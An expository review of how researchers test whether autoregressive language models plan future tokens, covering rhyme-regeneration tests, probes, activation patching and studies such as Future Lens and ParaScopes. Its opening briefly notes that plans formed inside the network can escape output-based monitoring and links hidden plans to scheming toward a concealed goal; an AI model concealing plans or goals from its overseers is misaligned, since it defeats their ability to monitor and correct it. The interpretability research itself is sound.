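# Behavioral versus mechanistic evidence for lookahead in autoregressive language models

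## What would it mean for a language model to look ahead?

An autoregressive language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes in everything written so far and outputs the next token. It does not output a draft of the rest of the sentence, and it cannot go back to fix a word. Yet the text often looks as if it required foresight. For example, a model may end the second line of a couplet on a rhyme, write "an" before a noun that turns out to begin with a vowel, or start a program by importing a library that only the last lines use.

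People think ahead when they use language. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) cite decades of linguistic research on this habit and ask whether language models share it. This matters in practice because anyone who monitors a model by reading its output will miss a plan that forms inside the network and never appears there. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) connect such hidden plans with scheming, where a model works towards a goal that it conceals.

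"Planning" means different things to different researchers, though, and telling the meanings apart takes some idea of what happens inside the network.

### How a model produces text

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, generates text. The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns each of the 50,400 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A rule then picks one, either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling). The program adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating until the text is complete.

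On each run, the network turns every token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each update them. GPT-J has 28 layers, and each of its vectors is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called a *hidden state*.

A layer does two things in turn. Its attention block brings in information from other positions. Its feed-forward block (also known as an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector it finds; each adds its output on top. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore write the hidden state as a running sum. With h(ℓ, i) for the hidden state after layer ℓ at position i:

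h(ℓ, i) = h(0, i) + everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added at position i

Here h(0, i) is the token's initial vector. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream* and picture it as a channel that every block reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

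Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each position receives a weighted mix of information from itself and the positions before it, never from later ones. So the hidden states at the end of a poem's first line, which the model computes before it writes any of the second, don't change as it writes, and every later position can still attend to them. Work done at the line break can affect the last word of the next line through the words the model emits in between, which become part of its input, or through attention to the earlier hidden states, which is the only route for a plan that doesn't show in the text.

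Every token gets the same amount of processing, one pass through the layers, however hard the choice is. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system which takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that this argument is also relevant to planning in hidden states, but reply that rhyming doesn't require much planning. People plan their speech despite limited capacities for planning, and simpler, heuristic planning may be enough for a line of verse. The fixed limit might even favour preparation, because a word that the model has partly worked out at earlier positions benefits from more than one pass.

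### Improvising a rhyme and planning one

Suppose a model has written the first of these two lines and then produces the second:

> The baker left her loaves outside to cool,  
> and fed the crumbs to children after school.

A model could arrive at "school" by improvising or by planning, two possibilities that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contrasts in its study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the model improvises, it writes words that make sense, one after another, and deals with the rhyme only when the last word is due. After "and fed the crumbs to children after", it chooses "school" because the word fits the phrase and rhymes with "cool". If the model plans, it already has "school" among its candidates for the ending by the end of the first line, and it writes "children after" because those words lead to "school".

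An improvising model can reach a point where no rhyme fits. After "and wiped the flour from her tired", the obvious next word is "eyes" or "hands", and it is hard to think of a noun in "-ool" that would work. This probably happens less often than one might expect, because the model can attend back to "cool" at every step. Some cases fall between planning and improvisation, such as a model that settles on "school" at the word "children", halfway through the line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, distinguishes the two by position. If an experimenter can push a model towards a rhyme word only immediately before that word is due, the result is compatible with improvisation. Evidence for planning has to come from an earlier position, such as the line break.

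We cannot tell which of these happened by reading the couplet. Sion (2026) illustrates the general point in *Before the Choice* with an agent at a junction. An observer sees the agent turn left, but the agent may have compared both routes, repeated a stored response to a familiar scene or followed some local rule.

### Lookahead, forward planning and backward planning

*Lookahead* is the weakest of the notions in use. A model looks ahead if its hidden states contain information about which token it will emit at a later position, whether or not the model uses that information.

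Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. After reading n tokens, a model must have an internal representation of some later token or concept, t, that meets two conditions. The first, *forward planning*, is that the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, with k greater than 1. This excludes the very next token, which every language model has to predict anyway. The second, *backward planning*, is that the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning intermediate words that t can naturally follow. In the couplet, forward planning means that a representation of "school" at the line break is part of the reason the line ends in "school", so removing it would tend to change the ending. Backward planning means that the representation is also part of the reason the line mentions children.

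Maar and colleagues use the same two names a little differently. For them, forward planning is creating an early representation that encodes properties of a later goal token, and backward planning is using that representation to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful only if the representation also helps to cause the goal token and the tokens in between make the goal more likely. "And fed the crumbs to children after" meets the last condition well, since "school" is a good guess even for a reader who never saw the first line. The representation only has to encode properties of the goal token, so a model may carry forward only the sound "-ool" and find the word later.

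So Hanna and Ameisen build the causal requirement into forward planning itself, while Maar and colleagues add it one step later. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter usage is safer because it keeps a separate word, lookahead, for information that is present but unused. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) draws much the same distinction for single locations in the network. A location has a *planning-compatible representation* if a classifier can read the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. To count as a *causally active planning site*, the location must also redirect the output towards a different rhyme when its hidden state is replaced with one from a poem with that rhyme.

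### Even numbers and the capital of Texas

Hanna and Ameisen defend the causal requirement with the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just output 6, its hidden state must contain something that identifies the 6, or the model could not go on to 8. But the sequence is so regular that the current number determines all the later ones, and the number k steps later is 6 + 2k. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, could therefore learn to read "12" from the state at "6", three steps early, and be right every time. The model only needs to add two to the last number, and it never has to represent 12 until it has output 10. The apparent foresight comes from the regularity of the sequence, so this is lookahead only in the weakest sense, and it is not planning. A model that outputs the same token forever is an even clearer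 example. Ordinary prose has milder ones, such as "once upon", after which the word "time" is two tokens away and nearly certain.

Their other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model that has read as far as "Texas" may already represent "Austin" at that position, before it has produced "is". If deleting that representation stopped the model from producing "Austin", that would establish forward planning. But "is" follows "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital happens to be, so a model without any information about Austin could predict it just as well. Unless the "Austin" representation helped to cause "is", there was no backward planning, and Hanna and Ameisen would not count the case as planning in their full sense. In "The person who does the books is an accountant", by contrast, the word before the noun does depend on the noun, since "bookkeeper" would require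 "a" instead of "an".

### Which future is there to foresee?

When a model writes the first word of a line, the last word does not exist yet. Under sampling, an unlikely draw early in the line can send the rest of it somewhere else. As *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes, predictions beyond the next token depend on the model's own outputs as well as on the text it started from. For a word w two tokens ahead, the probability is an average over everything that might come first:

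p(w two ahead) = Σᵥ p(v next) × p(w after v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, which for GPT-J means 50,400 terms. For a word three tokens ahead, there are about 2.5 billion combinations of tokens in between. A model does not compute all of these, but a hidden state can hold a compressed guess about where the text is likely to go, and that guess may cover several endings at once. For example, Lindsey and colleagues report that before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", internal features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Sion remarks that a probability distribution can represent several possible futures, so a model may look ahead without having committed to one.

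Under greedy decoding, the prompt fully determines the continuation. Finding that continuation still requires running every step, and the early hidden states are not guaranteed to reflect it. Those states also cannot contain anything about the future that the input does not already determine. On Sion's account, an experimenter can study how the model represents and organises information it has already received.

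A model can predict its own continuation or how an existing document continues. In ordinary pretraining it does the latter, because each next token comes from the document, regardless of what the model would have written. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and would have written "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an", and the model continues from there. When it generates text for a user, it has to continue from its own "a".

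Training can improve one kind of prediction while worsening the other. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helps turn a base model into a chat assistant. The chat-tuned models were worse at predicting existing documents and much better at predicting their own output. On their own text, their top-ranked next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the base models on either kind of text. Probes also read upcoming tokens more accurately from the hidden states of a chat-tuned Llama 2 model than from those of its base version, when each was writing its own text. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that chat-tuned models follow an implicit blueprint. But they also observe that these models' future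 tokens are easier to predict because the models generate more predictable text, which is a milder form of the even-number problem. A study that tests for lookahead on a model's own output may therefore get a different result from one that tests the same model on human writing.

### Four kinds of evidence

Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the internal computations that produce the outputs. Behavioural evidence for lookahead is statistical. Researchers compare many outputs and check whether earlier words fit a later one better than they would expect if the model were improvising.

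The other methods examine the model's internals, in varying depth. A probe tests whether a later word can be read from an earlier hidden state. Barez and colleagues class probing as correlational and do not count it as mechanistic unless a causal intervention supports it. In an intervention, researchers change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output. *Activation patching* replaces the hidden state with one from another run, and *steering* adds a vector meant to change the text in a particular way. An *attribution graph* traces one output token back to the internal features that raised or lowered its probability, including features active many positions earlier. Lindsey and colleagues compute these graphs on a simplified stand-in for the model, so they treat the findings as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model itself.

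## What can the text a model writes show on its own?

The behavioural evidence for lookahead comes from words that depend on a later word, as the article "an" depends on "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen prompt models with "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that continues with "an accountant" has matched its article to a noun it had not yet written. This could mean that the model had already represented the noun, but does not prove it.

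### The right article without the noun

Suppose that in the text a model learned from, three phrases can follow this prompt: "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "a bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "an auditor" with 0.1. The correct probability of "an" is the total for the phrases that begin with it:

p(an) = p(an accountant) + p(an auditor) = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

The same holds for any next token v, with a sum over every continuation c that could come after it:

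p(v) = Σ_c p(v followed by c)

A correct prediction of one token depends on everything that might follow it. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that next-token probabilities and whole-response probabilities can each be calculated from the other. The probability of the next token is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

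They also write the result in terms of scores, which a model turns into probabilities. A token's score is its own contribution plus a value term for everything that may follow, as in reinforcement learning, where the score of a move includes the value of the position it leads to. If the three phrases in the example have weights of 7, 2 and 1, and each weight is counted only at the noun, the articles contribute nothing of their own. The value term gives "an" a score of log(7 + 1) and "a" a score of log 2, which convert to probabilities of 8/10 and 2/10.

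This equivalence relates one set of probabilities to another and doesn't specify how a network computes either. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) draw from it in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, that training a model on next tokens in effect trains it to plan whole sequences. The equivalence also holds for bad predictors. For example, a model could pick "a" or "an" by tossing a coin and only then look for a noun that fits. Suppose it writes "a bookkeeper" half the time, "an accountant" about 44% of the time and "an auditor" about 6%. The only visible fault in its text is that "bookkeeper" appears too often. Its probabilities for the two "an" phrases add up to its probability for "an", as they must, and its articles always agree with its nouns, although no noun ever influenced an article.

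Agreement in a single sentence is therefore no evidence of lookahead. Correct frequencies are better evidence, but a model can reach 0.8 in more than one way. It may represent the likely nouns and weigh them, or it may have learned that "an" follows phrases about financial records four times in five. Training adjusts the model according to the probabilities it outputs, so either method can satisfy the training objective. If two models give the same probabilities after every possible input, no amount of output could tell them apart.

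In practice, no model can memorise an answer for every input, so unfamiliar inputs can help show whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, adapt the "wug test" that Jean Berko devised in 1958. English speakers who form the plural of the made-up word "wug" cannot be recalling it. Kim and Lee gave three small models a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with an invented token as the noun, and asked for an English translation. The Chinese doesn't indicate whether to use "a" or "an". Each invented token was an artificial vector, and the experimenters varied only the component that separates words that start with a vowel sound from other words. As they moved this component towards the vowel end, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an".

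The models could not have memorised which article goes with a token that never occurred in training. The task is still easier than the accountant sentence, because the noun already appears in the Chinese. The models also preferred "a" at the consonant end more strongly than they preferred "an" at the vowel end, which is consistent with "a" being by far the more common article. A model can get many articles right just by favouring "a", and the smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's tests wrote "a" every time.

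### Regenerating the end of a couplet

An article comes immediately before its noun or close to it, whereas a line of verse has room for more words leading up to its rhyme. Maar and colleagues devised a test of those words that needs no access to hidden states. A model first completes a couplet from its opening line. The researchers then remove the opening line and the last word of the second line, and the model supplies a new last word with no line to rhyme with. If the model still produces the intended rhyme unusually often, the words before it must favour that rhyme.

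Some of the rhymes written by the model Gemma 2 9B follow naturally from the words before them, and others seem forced. After a first line ending in "weep", the model wrote "For unspoken sorrows, secrets they gently keep", where "secrets they gently" already suggests "keep". After a first line ending in "brick", it wrote "And stood for years, a testament to stick", but hardly anyone who read "a testament to" would guess "stick". Another attempt at that couplet ended in "impervious to trick". These last two read as if the model had reached the end of the line and then used whatever rhymed.

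To turn this into a rate, Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, which are sets of rhyming words such as "king" and "ring". Each family had 20 test lines, and each model wrote a second line for each one 50 times, giving 1,000 couplets per family. They counted how often the regenerated word belonged to the intended family. Because some rhymes are common line endings, they used the average rate at which the other families turned up as the chance level. Over all ten families, this accounts for common sounds, since a sound like "-ight" raises the baseline for the other families as well as its own score.

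All 23 models beat chance. They came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and included base and instruction-tuned versions. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally did better. When the researchers steered the models towards a different rhyme, the resulting lines gave similar rates for the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that all these models plan backward successfully.

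### Could an improvising model pass?

Consider a model that writes with no regard for the rhyme and ends its line as soon as a suitable word happens to turn up. Suppose that at one place in ten its text strongly invites an "-ing" word, with a probability of 0.30, and that everywhere else the probability is 0.02. At a place chosen at random, the chance of an "-ing" word is

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048

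But this model ends its lines only where an "-ing" word has just appeared. The inviting places account for 0.030 of the 0.048, so 62.5% of its lines end at one of them. Remove the last word, regenerate it, and the chance of getting an "-ing" word back is

0.625 × 0.30 + 0.375 × 0.02 = 0.195

That is about four times the rate at random places, though the model never chose a word to prepare for the rhyme and only stopped where one already fitted. The figures are invented, but the effect would appear whenever some places suit a rhyme better than others and the model can choose where to stop. An improviser could therefore beat chance on this test.

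Actual models may have some of this freedom. Maar and colleagues report rhyming words that came before the line would naturally have ended, as such a stopping rule would produce. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied seem to work a little differently. The larger ones begin the second line with little planning and look back for the rhyme only after detecting that the line is nearly over. Such a model could still choose the last few words to lead into the rhyme, for example by writing "in the" before "night". The regeneration test removes a single word, so a model can pass it by preparing only the two words before the rhyme, even if no plan shaped the rest of the line.

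Researchers could separate these cases without examining the model's internals. For a baseline that includes the stopping effect, they could have the same model write unrhymed lines, cut them wherever a word from the target family happened to occur, and then regenerate them. A score above that baseline would need another explanation. Fixing the number of syllables would remove most of the model's choice about where to stop, and removing three or four words instead of one would show how far back the preparation reaches. The higher scores of larger models don't separate the cases, because a model that is better at recognising rhymes would also be better at stopping on them.

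A topic shared by both lines can also produce a rhyme. A first line about the night sky may well end in "night", and a second line on the same subject is likely to end in "light" or "bright" even if the model pays no attention to sound. Deleting the first line does not remove the topic, because the second line is still about it. The baseline does not correct for this either, because the comparison is with rhyme families whose first lines may be about other things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first lines, and in some families so many ended in the same word that Maar and colleagues replaced the lines they used to compute steering vectors. The test lines came from the original batches, so lines in one family may have had more in common than their rhyme.

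Ma and Rui wrote pairs of prompts for activation patching that would also help here. In one pair, the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" is matched with the same line ending in "fear". Others swap "grief" for "pain" or "dark" for "night". The topic stays nearly the same while the rhyme changes. If second lines written after "fright" led back to "-ight" words more often than those written after "fear", topic could hardly be the reason.

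With controls like these, text could show that a model's earlier words depend on the sound of a word it has not yet written. Without them, the result across 23 models rules out only a model whose second lines are unrelated to the first until the final word and end at an unrelated point. Even with the controls, the text would not show whether the model chose a particular word at the line break or was influenced by the first line's rhyme at each word.

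### When a model starts badly

Failures are hard to interpret too. A model that opens with a poor choice may have looked no further than the next token, or it may have been following a plan that it later dropped. Yan and colleagues argue for the second possibility. They treat the model as weighing up whole responses by Bayes' rule:

p(response given prompt) ∝ p(prompt given response) × p(response)

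The last factor is the *prior*, a general expectation about responses to this kind of task. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, which measures how well a response would account for this prompt. Yan and colleagues suggest that people write differently from the model, so the likelihood is vague when the context is only a human prompt, and the prior dominates. As the model adds its own words, the context becomes more like text it would write, and the likelihood becomes sharper.

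Suppose the prior favours response A over response B by three to one, while the prompt favours B by two to one. A is still ahead by three to two, so the model starts on A. Some sentences later, the context favours B by twelve to one, which puts B ahead by four to one, so the model switches to B. Anyone who tried to predict its later words from its early hidden states would have been misled, even though on this account the model was looking ahead all along.

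Yan and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In their first experiment, the models used greedy decoding to produce 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, each list with a different starting number. The researchers then fitted regressions to predict later numbers from earlier hidden states. R², the share of the variation a regression accounts for, fell steeply as the distance between the hidden state and the predicted number increased. But when they held that distance at eight tokens, roughly three guesses ahead, R² rose as the list grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen.

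The account predicts this rise, but repetition could also explain it. Greedy decoding often leads models to repeat themselves, and a list that has settled into a pattern, like the even numbers, is easy to forecast. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses, but a model may not supply them. The regressions also had thousands of inputs and only 69 lists to fit, which makes a close fit easier to get.

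Their second experiment used only the models' output. Each model saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the list with 64 of its own. The researchers then gave it only its own 64 numbers and asked for more. They did this 100 times for each of seven means. The table gives the average of the first number each model wrote.

| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own |
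|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 | −14.3 | −13.0 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 | −29.5 | −29.1 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 | −50.9 | −50.4 |

After real samples, the models tended to start too low, then corrected themselves, sometimes overshot, and eventually settled near the true mean. The low start is the false first step of the title. The evidence that self-written context reduces this bias is more mixed. For Llama, the two conditions differed statistically significantly at five of the seven means, but at two of those (30 and −30) the first number moved away from the true mean. For Qwen, none of the differences was significant.

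Yan and colleagues infer from the overshooting that the models were aware of the right sequence from the outset. That seems too strong, because a model with no plan for the sequence could compare its latest numbers with the earlier ones, find them too low and overcompensate. They also acknowledge as a major limitation that they did not test free text. Still, their account gives a coherent way for a model to look ahead and still begin badly, so a poor opening does not show that a model lacks lookahead.

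Some errors support a firm but narrow conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models small subtraction problems about dogs, and models with fewer than 14 billion parameters produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog", where the number is correct but the verb doesn't agree with it. Backward planning failed in that sentence, because whatever the model represented about the number when it wrote "are" did not lead it to write "is" instead. The sentence doesn't show whether the model worked out the 1 before it wrote the verb or only afterward.

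## Does a readable later word show that the model prepared for it?

Researchers have to look at a model's hidden states to find out when it works out the 1 in "there are 1 dog", and they usually do this with a probe. If a probe can read a later word from a state the model computed several tokens earlier, that is lookahead, at least in the weakest sense. It is harder to show that the model had prepared for the word, because the information may be in the state for some other reason, and the probe may have computed part of the answer itself.

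### What a probe computes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the simplest kind, a linear probe, as

p(y given h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state and y is the answer, for example one of four animals. The matrix A has one row of weights for each possible answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in that answer's row, adds up the results and adds the answer's offset from b. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b but doesn't change the language model.

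For GPT-J, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a probe for four animals needs about 16,000 weights. A probe that can name any of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary needs about 206 million. Some researchers also insert a layer between the hidden state and the answer:

p(y given h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

The function g replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations, such as a pond and a leap together, while a linear probe can only add up the separate contributions of each. But Hewitt and Liang point out that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could recover the prompt from the hidden state and predict the later word by itself.

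### What a good score has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common answer. In Hanna and Ameisen's article dataset, 86 of the 108 professions take "a", so a probe that always answered "a" would be right about 80% of the time without using the hidden state.

Short word sequences, such as "once upon a time", give a stricter baseline. A hidden state nearly always identifies the current token, so a probe can learn a table of common phrases. The probe's accuracy is interesting only to the extent that it exceeds that of a table built from the same words without the hidden state.

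Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. In the real task, the probe predicts each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so that "cat" might have label 17 wherever it occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

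| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One extra layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One extra layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes had similar accuracy on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

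*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because random labels make a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language, since a lookup table with no learned weights solves it optimally. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, particularly on how easily words can be identified from them. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right because it doesn't show that the property is missing from the hidden states.

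Random labels don't address a further problem with using probes to test for lookahead. Suppose a story begins beside a pond and the model later introduces a frog. A probe could learn that ponds tend to precede frogs. Because this is a real regularity and not a memorised label, the probe would do well on the real task and badly on the control. Its high selectivity would still not show that the model had prepared for the frog. A better baseline would be a second probe trained only on the words of the prompt, or on a different model's hidden states for the same prompt. If the second probe does just as well, the first may only be using the mention of a pond to predict the frog.

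### Reading the token after next

Pal and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with Future Lens. They took a hidden state from one layer and position in GPT-J and tried to recover the tokens that the model would predict up to three places beyond the next one. For example, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" next, and they tested whether "York" could also be recovered from the hidden state at "in".

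They read the states in four ways. One linear probe predicted the later token directly from the hidden state. Another linear map predicted the model's final hidden state at the later position, which GPT-J's own output layer then turned into a token. The other two methods transplanted the hidden state into a separate run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt and recorded what the model then predicted. One of these used a prompt the researchers wrote, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used ten artificial input vectors, trained to extract as much information as possible about the later tokens from the transplanted state.

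The trained prompt did best, with an accuracy of more than 48% at layer 14, which is the paper's best-known result. Accuracy here means how often the most probable token in the transplanted run was also GPT-J's top prediction in the original run, whether or not that prediction matched the document. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked in the last layer. The two linear methods reached roughly 25% at layer 14, and a table of word pairs counted from 900,000 documents reached 20.1% for the token after next.

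The 48% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The 1,000 test positions all came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. So the later tokens were most readable where the text was easiest to continue, as in the even-number example.

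According to the formulas for the two transplant methods, the second run also receives the original next token before it predicts the one after. A model that has just read "New" has a fair chance of continuing with "York" whatever hidden state is transplanted. The linear methods don't receive that token, and they beat the word-pair baseline by only about five percentage points. A natural control would keep the trained prompt and the word "New" but transplant a hidden state from an unrelated text.

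Still, Pal and colleagues made a reasonable case that single hidden states carry some information beyond the next token. Accuracy was about the same or slightly lower on names of several tokens, so the result was not limited to famous names. They did not describe the result as planning.

### Reading the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked much further ahead in *ParaScopes*, where they tried to recover a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the blank line before it. By their definition, a model plans at some scale if information about its text at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that aren't there, and that a failed probe doesn't rule a plan out.

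Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one method, they copied the hidden states at the blank line, from every layer, into a fresh run that contained only a blank line, and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that a separate program, SONAR, could turn into text. They scored the results by their similarity to the paragraph the model had actually written. A fresh attempt with the full context scored 0.82.

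The "cheat" baselines gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph but no hidden states. The linear map scored 0.55 and the copied states 0.43, while a run that saw five real tokens scored 0.50 and a run that saw none scored 0.20. The hidden states were therefore roughly as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. They mostly revealed the subject rather than the wording, so this result does not show that the model had chosen five tokens in advance. In ratings by another language model, the linear map found at least a related subject in 76% of cases. It matched details with some supporting facts in only 3%, compared with 15% for the copied states and 79% for the fresh attempt.

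The prompts asked for an article or a chapter with a given title that covered a short list of topics, so a hidden state that merely summarised the request would reveal a good deal about the subject of the next paragraph. Neither the blank run nor the cheat baselines included the request. A probe given only the prompt and the preceding paragraphs would have been a useful addition.

A further test on Gemma 2 9B is more informative because it shows when the next paragraph's content becomes readable. Pochinkov and colleagues copied states from positions around the break between two paragraphs on different topics. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They describe the model as relatively myopic, meaning that its computation mostly concerns the current paragraph. When they tried to read an outline of the entire response from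 the end of the prompt, they mostly recovered its general subject.

### Reading the whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, draw a bolder conclusion from the end of the prompt. They trained probes with one extra layer on the hidden states from which a model produces its first token. The probes predicted six properties of the response:

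- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a mathematics problem
- which animal would appear in the continuation of a story
- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning
- whether that kind of answer would be correct
- whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly

The main experiments used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them base models and four tuned to follow instructions. Predictions of length and number of steps correlated well with the actual values, especially for the tuned models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing, even when Dong and colleagues tested them on a different set of prompts from the one used in training, such as stories from another collection. Larger models within a family gave better results. Dong and colleagues conclude that models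 plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

The test on new prompts rules out a probe that has memorised one dataset, but the probe may still have learned something general about prompts. A question about why the oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a problem with more quantities usually takes more steps. Anyone can predict these differences from the question, without knowing whether the model planned its answer.

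The probes could partly predict whether a model would get a medical question wrong, but it would be strange to say that the model planned the error. The hidden state more plausibly reflects how difficult or unfamiliar the question is. If a probe can predict an error that the model didn't plan, then successfully predicting length or an animal isn't enough to show that the model planned those either.

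Multiple-choice answers are more interesting, because a model may well choose an option while it reads the question and then write an explanation that leads to it. But the model could also have a rough preference for that option that doesn't affect the explanation, and reach the same option later because the question makes it likely. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The models did much worse than the probes, which Dong and colleagues interpret as a gap between implicit planning and explicit self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the probes were trained on many prompts paired with the lengths of the resulting answers, whereas the models had at most a few examples.

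To enlarge their datasets, Dong and colleagues cut responses off several tokens before the key word and added the hidden states at the cut. They kept each original and its shortened versions in the same split, so no test response appeared in training. But the enlarged data mixes states from the end of the prompt with states from partway through a response, where the words already written may reveal the answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the readable information influences the response.

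### Swapping the animal

Hanna and Ameisen examined that question using the animal stories. They gave each model the first sentence of a story and asked it to add one sentence introducing a new animal. From 1,000 stories, they kept those in which the model chose one of its four most common animals, which usually left at least 600. They then trained a probe with 64 units to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

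The probing result replicated. For Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 combines precision (how often the probe's predictions of an animal are correct) and recall (how many of that animal's appearances the probe detects). Random guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25. Qwen-3 8B and 32B came close to 0.6, while the other Qwen-3 models stayed below 0.5.

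Next, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced the hidden states at the last position of the first prompt, at every layer, with those from the second prompt. If the last position determined the animal, the model should have produced the animal from the second story. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested. In most cases the animal didn't change.

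Replacing every layer gave the test a good chance of detecting a plan, because the experimenters swapped everything the probe could have read at that position and did not need to know which layer held the plan or in what form. The swap also guaranteed that the first word of the continuation came from the second story. Later positions that attended back to the end of the prompt received only the swapped states from there, yet the animal stayed the same.

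The swap covered only one position, so the model could still attend to the rest of the first story when it named an animal. If the story mentioned a pond, "frog" would remain a good choice. A plan stored at several positions could also have survived the swap. Hanna and Ameisen note that if several features determine the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them to see a strong effect. They add that the swap worked better in Llama-3 8B than in the other models. The result is therefore strong evidence against a decisive plan at the last position, but weaker evidence against a plan elsewhere.

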